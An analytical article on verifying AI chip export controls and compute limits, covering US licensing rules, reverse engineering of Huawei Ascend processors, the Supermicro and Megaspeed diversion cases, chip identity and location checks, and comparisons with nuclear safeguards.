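American rules now depend heavily on who will use the chips and how many they will use. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption that it would refuse H200 exports to China with a review of each application on its merits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

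In May the bureau confirmed that a licence requirement from 2023 also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But since 2009 the bureau had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore still rent them in a third country.

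A rule that took effect on 19 November narrowed this exception. Its stated purpose is to stop buyers from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The table gives the main provisions, including those described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Several provisions also cover Macau and other places under an American arms embargo.

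| What somebody wants to do | American policy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Export chips up to roughly the H200's level from the United States to China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Export more powerful chips to China | Licence needed; officials presume refusal | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country | Licence needed; officials presume refusal | Bureau of Industry and Security; CM Trade Law |
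| Supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power | Licence needed | Morrison Foerster |
| Supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed, except for qualifying American users | Morrison Foerster |

Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit of 12 million equals about 750 H100s.

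Suppose a data centre outside China has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, which keeps it below the limit. Renting the company 500 more would put it over the limit, although no chip would move and the building would use no more electricity. The rule covers such changes of use, and it adds together data centres that operators have linked to work as one. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

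For now, few H200s are reaching China legally. In July, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries were negligible. Huang has since resigned (The Straits Times, *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future*, 2026). On 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, which include the H200, to China (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026).

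### How many chips, and for how long

Eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity, is roughly enough for a bomb wherever it is. No number of chips has the same meaning, because a small group can do the same calculation as a large one if it has more time. Let *C* be the number of operations in a training run, *N* the number of chips and *r* the number of operations each chip sustains per second. The run then takes:

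*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. The table shows how long smaller and larger groups of these chips would take to complete training runs of three sizes.

| H100s | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
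| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 16 | about 500 years | about 50 years | about 5 years |

These figures assume that a thousand chips work exactly a thousand times as fast as one. Real clusters are slower than that because the chips have to exchange results, and some wait for data or break down. The larger clusters would therefore need somewhat more time than the table shows, and much more if the connections between chips were slow.

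A developer with half the chips can train the same model in twice the time, whereas half the plutonium needed for a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. Patel similarly told Huang that his argument did not depend on "some key threshold of compute", since any additional amount would help. This is a good reason to worry about each shipment, but it also makes chips less like plutonium. A government that wants to limit them has to choose a number, such as 2,700 H20s or 750 H100s, because there is no physical threshold to base the limit on.

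A Chinese company can rent up to 750 H100s without triggering the November rule. With all 750, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years, but a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take only about 39 days. Whether the limit is strict or lax therefore depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires.

It also depends on what the computation is for, which can't be determined from the number of operations. A cap on training doesn't cover the danger Patel described from running many copies of a finished model. The training may have finished long before, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

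### Thresholds that fall as algorithms improve

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor *g*, the training time becomes *C* / (*g* × *N* × *r*). A tenfold improvement in algorithms therefore shortens the run as much as using ten times as many chips.

Huang told Patel that chips were improving by about 25% a year through advances in manufacturing, whereas computer science could still deliver a tenfold gain. At that rate, chips would take about ten years to become ten times faster. Two tenfold gains in algorithms would reduce a requirement of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>24</sup>, so 16 chips could finish in about five years instead of 500. Huang did not say how quickly such gains would arrive, but if the requirement halved every year, it would fall a hundredfold in under seven years.

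The amount of plutonium a bomb needs is much less flexible. A designer can save some by surrounding the plutonium with material that reflects neutrons back into it, or by squeezing it with explosives, but no published paper could let another country build a bomb from a hundredth as much. For a bare sphere, the mass needed to sustain a chain reaction is inversely proportional to the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the mass to a quarter. Cutting it a hundredfold by compression alone would require ten times the normal density, which is far beyond what conventional explosives can do to a lump of metal.

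An AI agreement would therefore have to revise its limits repeatedly. Baker suggests lowering a training threshold over time so that it still covers the risky models, but a lower threshold is harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined when each kind of enforcement would fail as the necessary computation shrank. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. A secret data centre just under that size would need more than nine months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP were enough, a data centre a tenth of that size could finish in a month.

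Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would become unworkable first. They expect governments could still track new chips from the factory and monitor those at known sites, although the cost would rise as more people became able to break the rules. This expectation rests partly on the assumption that a strict enough system, with inspectors on site and the power to shut a data centre down, would be technically sufficient. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which would matter more as the requirement fell.

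### Where the comparison with uranium holds

Nuclear material, like chips, has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Enriched uranium fuels power stations, and research reactors produce medical isotopes. Low-enriched fuel cannot explode like a bomb, and becomes a weapons risk mainly if somebody enriches it further or extracts plutonium from it after use. So "dangerous in itself" describes separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium better than nuclear material in general. Baker lists the need to check nationwide stocks of dual-use items as one similarity between nuclear and AI verification. Nuclear inspectors check these stocks through declarations and accounting, without a ban on the material.

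On this view, an input is worth controlling if a violator cannot do without it, few people can make it and inspectors can count it. Whether it is itself a weapon matters less. AI chips do well by this standard. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Only three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They argue that production is therefore easy enough to monitor, and that governments could halt it as a last resort. Electricity has no such bottleneck, which answers Huang's comparison. His claim that China can make its own chips is harder to answer, because a count at a few foreign factories would miss those chips.

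The comparison with uranium works less well once the chips are in use. Enrichment changes the uranium itself, but an AI chip used to train a forbidden model has the same circuits as one used to recommend films.

### What a perfect chip detector would miss

Imagine a device that locates every AI chip in a country and never makes a mistake. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a probability *p* that a data centre has carried out a forbidden training run, and the device shows that the building is full of chips. It would show the same thing if the operator had done only lawful work. The updated probability is:

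*p* × 1 / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1) = *p*

An inspector who finds a chip cannot tell from that alone whether a violation took place, whereas uranium at an undeclared site contradicts the state's declaration simply by being there.

The detector would be more useful for clearing countries with few chips. A thousand H100s running all year at the rate used above would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the detector showed that a country had only a thousand, inspectors could rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP there within the year. But the country's developers might still have rented chips abroad, or better algorithms might have made a smaller run just as dangerous.

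Negotiators could make the detector more useful by restricting where chips may be kept. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every group of chips above a threshold must be in a monitored facility. A large group in an unregistered warehouse would then be a violation regardless of what it had computed, much as undeclared plutonium is. Inside the registered facilities, inspectors would still need evidence of what the chips had been doing.

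The registration threshold would also have to keep falling. Exempting groups of 16 chips seems safe while training a dangerous model requires 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because 16 chips would need 500 years to do it. If the requirement fell to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, they could do it in six months.

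## Huawei's Ascend processors: what taking a chip apart reveals about its origin

In October 2024, news broke that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart and sells its findings, had opened a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and identified silicon made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, so observers had assumed that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was producing the 910B. Huawei's Ascend processors had seemed to support Huang's claim that China can make its own AI chips.

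TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a circuit board that carries the processor, and sanded the processor down, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Huawei had published no documentation for the board or the processor. TechInsights told TSMC about its findings before publishing them, and TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024). TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip," as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

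TechInsights (2025) then examined the more powerful Ascend 910C and again found silicon from TSMC, this time in multiple samples, along with components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The Korean parts were HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that sits beside an AI processor's main silicon (GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'*).

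### How analysts take a processor apart

An AI processor looks like a single block, but its protective package usually holds several dies, the thin rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits. Laboratories vary the order of the work, but a full teardown goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts X-ray the package to locate the dies. They remove any metal lid, then grind away the surrounding material or dissolve it in hot acid.
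2. They measure and photograph each die. Infrared light passes through silicon, so they can photograph some of the circuits from the back.
3. They look for markings. Designers often draw a logo, part number or year into the metal layers.
4. They polish or etch away the metal wiring one layer at a time, photographing each layer under an electron microscope.
5. They use a beam of ions to cut out a slice less than 100 nanometres (nm) thick, and view the transistors and wires edge-on in a more powerful electron microscope. X-rays given off by the slice show which elements it contains.
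6. They compare the dimensions and materials with those of chips from known factories.

The later steps matter because photographs alone can mislead. Earlier pictures reported by Tom's Hardware showed that the 910B's main die was considerably larger than that of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. Tom's Hardware suggested that SMIC, the 910B's presumed manufacturer, had packed the transistors less densely. It considered larger processing cores an unlikely explanation, but a photograph of the layout could not show which explanation was correct.

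### Why a factory's process is hard to disguise

A process is the sequence of hundreds of steps a factory uses to build a chip's transistors and wiring. It determines how close together these parts can be, which materials separate them and what shape they take. All chips made with the same process share many of these features, whoever designed them.

Even similar manufacturing processes differ in detail. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes with its N+3 process. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026) compares the teardown's measurements with those of TSMC's N6 process. The fins in the table are the thin upright walls of silicon that form the transistors.

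| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fin height divided by width | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Spacing between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard block of circuitry | 228 nm | about 240 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

Gate spacing alone cannot distinguish the two processes, but the other measurements can. The 12 nm difference in block height is about 22 times the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. A good electron microscope can resolve that unit, so an analyst can measure the difference against the crystal.

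The method of manufacture leaves marks too. SMIC does not have the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it prints lines 128 nm apart, coats both sides of each line, and removes the original, which halves the spacing to 64 nm. Repeating the process produces fins 32 nm apart. SMIC uses the same technique for the finest wires, where the microscope shows slanted walls and a build-up of material at the bottom of the trenches.

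Analysts still have to weigh the measurements together. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that SMIC spaces its finest wires more closely than Intel does in its newer 18A process, but fits 38% fewer transistors into the same area.

A manufacturer can easily leave its logo off a die, but disguising the manufacturing process is much harder. It would have to change the spacing, shapes and materials of the chip's features, redesign the standard blocks from which customers build their circuits, and retune its machines until enough chips worked. This would be expensive to do for one secret customer, and the chips would still carry traces of the new process.

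Imitation is a more plausible problem. SMIC had copied earlier TSMC technology, and heise online considered whether SMIC had now copied TSMC more closely than anyone expected. TechInsights could compare the 910B with another Huawei chip, the Kirin 9000S, which it had already attributed to SMIC.

### How the die led to Sophgo

TSMC's business records helped explain how its silicon had reached Huawei. Two people told Reuters (2025) that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company that ordered the chips as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the teardown, and the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

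A chipmaker sees the design it manufactures but not necessarily where the finished product goes, as TSMC noted in its 2024 annual report. The report also disclosed that one type of chip TSMC had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company. But Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that the chip's design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

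Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. Nobody could have worked out any of these totals by opening a few processors.

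TSMC could have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more over the affair, according to Reuters' sources. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, and $1 billion is about twice the House committee's figure of roughly $500 million for the silicon. In February 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, described a $252 million settlement with another company as its second-highest penalty ever. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so TSMC could not yet have received a billion-dollar penalty. The House committee's chairman still called the penalty "potential" in August, and there has been no sign of a settlement since.

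The rules for chipmakers changed earlier, in January 2025, when the United States introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It requires manufacturers to presume that chips made with 16 nm, 14 nm or more advanced processes are restricted AI chips unless an exception applies. The House Select Committee on China objected in a separate report that Chinese designers could still qualify for an exception by keeping their chips below 30 billion transistors. At the density listed in the table for TSMC's N6 process, 30 billion transistors would fill about 280 square millimetres.

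The November 2026 rule that limits remote access to chips also narrows the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) explains that manufacturers can no longer rely on a customer's stated specifications alone. The change could disrupt supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, because the same processes make those too. Analysts therefore can't establish that a die is for AI by identifying its process, and have to study its circuits instead.

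### Where the evidence runs out

A die does well on two of the tests that uranium particles pass: its manufacturer cannot build it without leaving evidence of the process, and that evidence remains after years in a warehouse. The die's structure reveals how it was made, just as the composition of extremely depleted uranium pointed to calutrons in Iraq.

Determining when a chip was made is harder. TSMC could lawfully make chips for Huawei before mid-September 2020, and Huawei stockpiled many of them. At the end of 2023, Huawei introduced a laptop with a processor that TSMC had made in 2020. A die made in August 2020 and one made with the same process two years later could be physically indistinguishable, although only the first was legal. Silicon has no counterpart to the americium that dated North Korea's plutonium. Manufacturers often print a date on the package, but that is a record someone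 could falsify.

The memory in the 910C poses the same problem. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of new American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Finding Samsung memory in a processor therefore does not prove that anyone smuggled it. Epoch AI still regards memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, so inspectors would want to know when each stack crossed the border as well as who made it.

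A teardown also covers only the processors that analysts open. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei uses dies from both TSMC and SMIC. If one processor in ten contained a die from a second factory, a random sample of five would include no such processor 59% of the time, and inspectors would need to open 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Opening a processor usually destroys it, so the owner might reasonably object.

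Above all, inspectors would need to have the processors. TechInsights could buy an undocumented Huawei card, but a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to sell any of the cards inside it. The evidence in a die also stays sealed inside its package, rather than escaping as uranium dust does.

A die also would not show where it had been or what it had computed. Its transistors get their shape in the factory, before anyone trains a model on them. Use may wear them slightly but does not leave a copy of the calculations in their structure.

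### Whether a swipe could find an AI data centre

Computing equipment might still leave residue on the walls and floor. TSMC names tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold among the metals in its products. Solder is mostly tin, often with a little silver and copper, and circuit boards contain copper, glass fibre and plastics treated with flame retardants. Plugging in a connector can rub off specks of its plating, and fans can spread them. Liquid-cooling systems sometimes leak water mixed with glycol and corrosion inhibitors, and a few operators submerge their servers in oils or fluorinated liquids.

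An inspector who took wipe samples from an emptied hall might therefore collect some of these substances. Metals and some fluorinated compounds could last for years. But phones, cars and televisions contain the same metals, and glycol is also used as antifreeze. Cryptocurrency miners also submerge their machines in coolant, so an unusual coolant might indicate that somebody had packed a lot of computers into a small space, but not that they had used them for AI.

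Suppose nine in ten AI data centres and half of all other server halls left a certain mixture of residues. If an inspector initially put the chance that an empty hall had housed AI chips at 1%, finding the mixture would raise that estimate to only about 1.8%.

Isotopes would be unlikely to show what a processor has run, because it only moves electric charge and neither separates isotopes nor turns one into another. A speck of tin from an AI server should have the same mix of isotopes as tin from the same source in any other computer, whatever programs the two machines ran.

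This case against a chemical marker rests on materials and physics, not on a field trial. A trial could resemble those that the IAEA ran at nuclear plants in the 1990s. Inspectors would take swipe samples from AI data centres, ordinary server halls, cryptocurrency mines and electronics workshops, while the equipment was running and after it was removed. Laboratories would then try to sort the samples without knowing where each had come from. The hardest samples to tell apart would be those from two halls with identical servers, one used to train a large model and the other to answer customers' questions, because there is no known reason why their dust should differ.

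## Supermicro and Megaspeed: following chips by serial number and inspection

Analysts had to open Huawei's processors to learn who had made them. Investigators tracing smuggled Nvidia chips already know the maker, and each chip has its own serial number, but they have to find out where the chips have gone. According to American prosecutors, auditors visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in 2025 to confirm that it held a shipment of AI servers, but what they saw were replicas that did not work.

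### What the inspectors were shown

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers that hold AI chips in data centres. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men broke its rules.

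In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the defendants had a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for other periods but say most of the remaining servers went there too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

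As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Over the course of the scheme, the defendants allegedly displayed thousands of replica servers, including at a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared that December for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas before the visit.

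An inspector who compared stickers with a list could have found that everything matched, so switching on a few servers would have been a much better test. If half the servers in a hall are replicas and an inspector picks five at random, the chance that all five work is about 3%. If nearly all are replicas, testing one or two would be enough. But the inspector has to choose the servers, and there has to be power to run them.

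Estimating the servers' power use could also have raised doubts. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, running them all would take about 120 megawatts, not counting cooling, and should produce a very large electricity bill. The indictment alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought.

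The length of notice also matters, because replicas take time to set up. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally gives a state 24 hours' notice of a visit, and sometimes only two hours. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check chipmaking machines in China, which can take weeks or months to get, and Chinese security personnel escort them, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee on China.

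Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A new indictment, unsealed on 8 December, added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*). No jury has yet tested the evidence. The indictment also alleges that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, a company already under investigation.

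### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that runs data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), worth at least $4.6 billion including the machines around them. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Both figures come from a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI.

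In nuclear material accounting terms, 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, are unaccounted for. Measurement error can explain a gap in a uranium balance, but GPUs are easier to count than uranium is to measure. However, the import figure and the catalogue may not cover the same chips. Chips that were in storage, in transit, lawfully resold or at a site Nvidia had not visited would be counted as imports but missing from the catalogue, as would any that arrived after Nvidia's visits. The gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, and the range Epoch AI uses for the number diverted starts at zero.

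Chips have one great advantage over uranium in this kind of accounting, because each has its own serial number. South Africa's inspectors could calculate how much uranium-235 was missing, but they could not identify the missing atoms. If Nvidia has the serial numbers of every chip Megaspeed imported and every chip at Megaspeed's sites, it can compare the two lists and identify each missing chip. If one of those chips later turned up in China, that would be strong evidence of diversion.

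Megaspeed and Nvidia give different accounts of the inspections. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with American inspections and had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Huang also told lawmakers Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

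Nvidia has a conflict of interest as an inspector because it sold the chips. A census that Megaspeed pays for has a similar weakness, unless outsiders can check the chips themselves.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling did not end the supply either. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware afterwards (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of the earlier imports, about $34,000 per GPU, that would be about 23,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. The total of 136,000 may already include some of these GPUs.

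The December indictment describes one way a barred customer could keep buying. Supermicro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about February 2025. According to Inquisitr, prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Even if every serial number on such an order were genuine and every invoice present, the seller's records would list the wrong customer.

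Megaspeed is not a defendant and calls its business "legitimate and lawful". The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

### How investigators found out

Neither investigation is known to have begun with someone reading a chip's identity. American officials say the Megaspeed inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024 (News Made Clear, *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024*, 2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales involving Megaspeed (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). Journalists later compared imports with inventory. At Supermicro, the size of Company-1's orders worried the compliance staff.

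Other cases left clues in paperwork. The House Select Committee on China describes one in which the stated buyers were in Singapore and Malaysia but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. In another, warehouse workers allegedly relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and misdescribed them for export. Evidence also came from people in the trade. More than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal spoke to 25 of them. One broker described an order so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation.

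All this evidence consists of records and testimony. Investigators found violations by noticing that two records disagreed, which works only if at least one was kept honestly. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over server exports to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges are true, some of those involved worked for companies whose records investigators rely on.

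The committee calls enforcement "largely reactive" because it often starts after the chips have moved. The known cases also provide little information about undetected ones. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. That uncertainty helps explain why its estimate of the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

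### Labels and built-in identities

A chip picks up several identifiers on its way to a data centre. The factory tests the silicon and gives it an identifier. Another factory mounts it on a circuit board with a serial number, and a company such as Supermicro puts the board in a server with its own serial number. Sales records link the server to a buyer, and customs records link a shipment to a port. If every company kept and shared its records, an inspector could follow one chip from the factory to the rack.

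The weak point of tracking hardware by serial number is that the number can be separated from the hardware. Anyone can move a sticker to another machine. Software can also read a serial number stored in a board's memory. That number is harder to fake than a sticker, but someone with the right tools may be able to rewrite it or swap the part that stores it.

Manufacturers can instead put the identity into the silicon by permanently changing a row of microscopic fuses, each of which then represents a 0 or a 1. A plain number stored this way still has a flaw, since a fake device could simply repeat it. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips therefore also hold a secret key, which a verifier can test without learning it:

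1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a digital signature for that number.
3. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer certified when it made the chip.

A recording of an old reply fails, because the random number is different each time. An empty metal box cannot reply at all.

A physically unclonable function instead identifies a chip by random variations in its manufacture. One common design uses ordinary memory cells. When the chip powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending mostly on tiny differences between its transistors. The factory cannot control those differences, so every chip has its own start-up pattern.

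Some cells vary from one start-up to the next, so the verifier looks for a close match. If it compares 1,000 cells and 10% of them change between readings, two readings of the same chip will differ in about 100 places, while readings of two different chips will differ in about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the cells are independent. A limit of 300 differences therefore separates the two cases well. Designers can also correct the errors and turn the pattern into a secret key, so the chip doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. Although these patterns are called physically unclonable functions, researchers with laboratory equipment have copied some of them onto other chips.

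| Identifier | Part of the chip? | What an inspector needs in order to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a box or server | No | A look at the label |
| Serial number in a board's memory | No | Power and software |
| Number or secret key in fuses | Yes | Power, software and, for a key, the manufacturer's certificate |
| Physically unclonable function | Yes | Power, a circuit that reads the pattern, and an earlier reading or a key derived from it |

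The start-up pattern is the closest thing in this table to a residue, because it arises unintentionally and lasts as long as the chip does. But it comes from manufacturing, and it is useless without a factory record to compare it with. IAEA analysts similarly needed parts from Pakistan for comparison when they traced the particles found in Iran.

These identities don't spread the way uranium dust does, so a key in a smuggled GPU is useless to an inspector who cannot send the GPU a message. Inspectors could have used built-in identities to expose the replicas in the warehouse, but not to find the real servers.

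### What a reply time can prove

A chip with a secret key could help show its own location if it is connected to a network. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A verifier can send a random number from a server at a known place, called a landmark, and time the signed reply. If the reply takes *T* milliseconds, the signal has travelled there and back in that time, so the distance to the chip is at most:

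*d* = 200 × *T* / 2 = 100 × *T* km

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds. If the signals travelled through fibre, the chip is within 600 km, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. It cannot be on Hainan, the Chinese island province about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use that speed. This raises the limit to 900 km, which still rules out Hainan.

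The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip's key is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the cable may take an indirect route. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The method works poorly near a border, since 1 millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. It also fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another device close to the landmark.

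Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that can estimate a chip's location partly from such delays, starting with its Blackwell generation. Installation is optional, and Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for customers to monitor their own equipment. It may help an honest company find a stolen server, but a smuggler has good reason not to install it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make a check of this kind compulsory. The original text called for location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment. The bill had not become law by the spring of 2026, when the House Select Committee on China urged Congress to pass it. The committee describes a more flexible version, in which the Commerce Department would have to require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips exported from the United States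 but could choose any technical measures that reliably detect diversion.

Even under a compulsory check, some chips would not respond. If all 136,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs had been under such a system and 86,000 had responded from the right places, someone would still have had to look for the other 50,000. Chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in crates or in data centres with no outside connection. A rule could require owners to account for every unresponsive chip within a few days, by reconnecting it or showing it to an inspector. Failing to do so would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would learn of a missing chip within days. They would still learn nothing about chips that never carried the mechanism, such as older exports and the processors China makes for itself.

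## Counting the world's AI chips: how close a material balance for compute can come

Journalists discovered Megaspeed's missing GPUs by comparing the company's imports with its inventory. To rule out a secret AI data centre, inspectors would have to make the same comparison for the whole world, establishing how many chips factories have made and where they all are now. Nobody has all of this information. The closest attempt is *AI Chip Owners*, a database of ownership estimates that the research organisation Epoch AI bases on company disclosures and analysts' reports.

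### A trial balance for the end of 2025

A trial balance is an accountant's first check that the figures in a ledger add up. Koopmanschap and Barten report one for AI chips, using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million had a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else.

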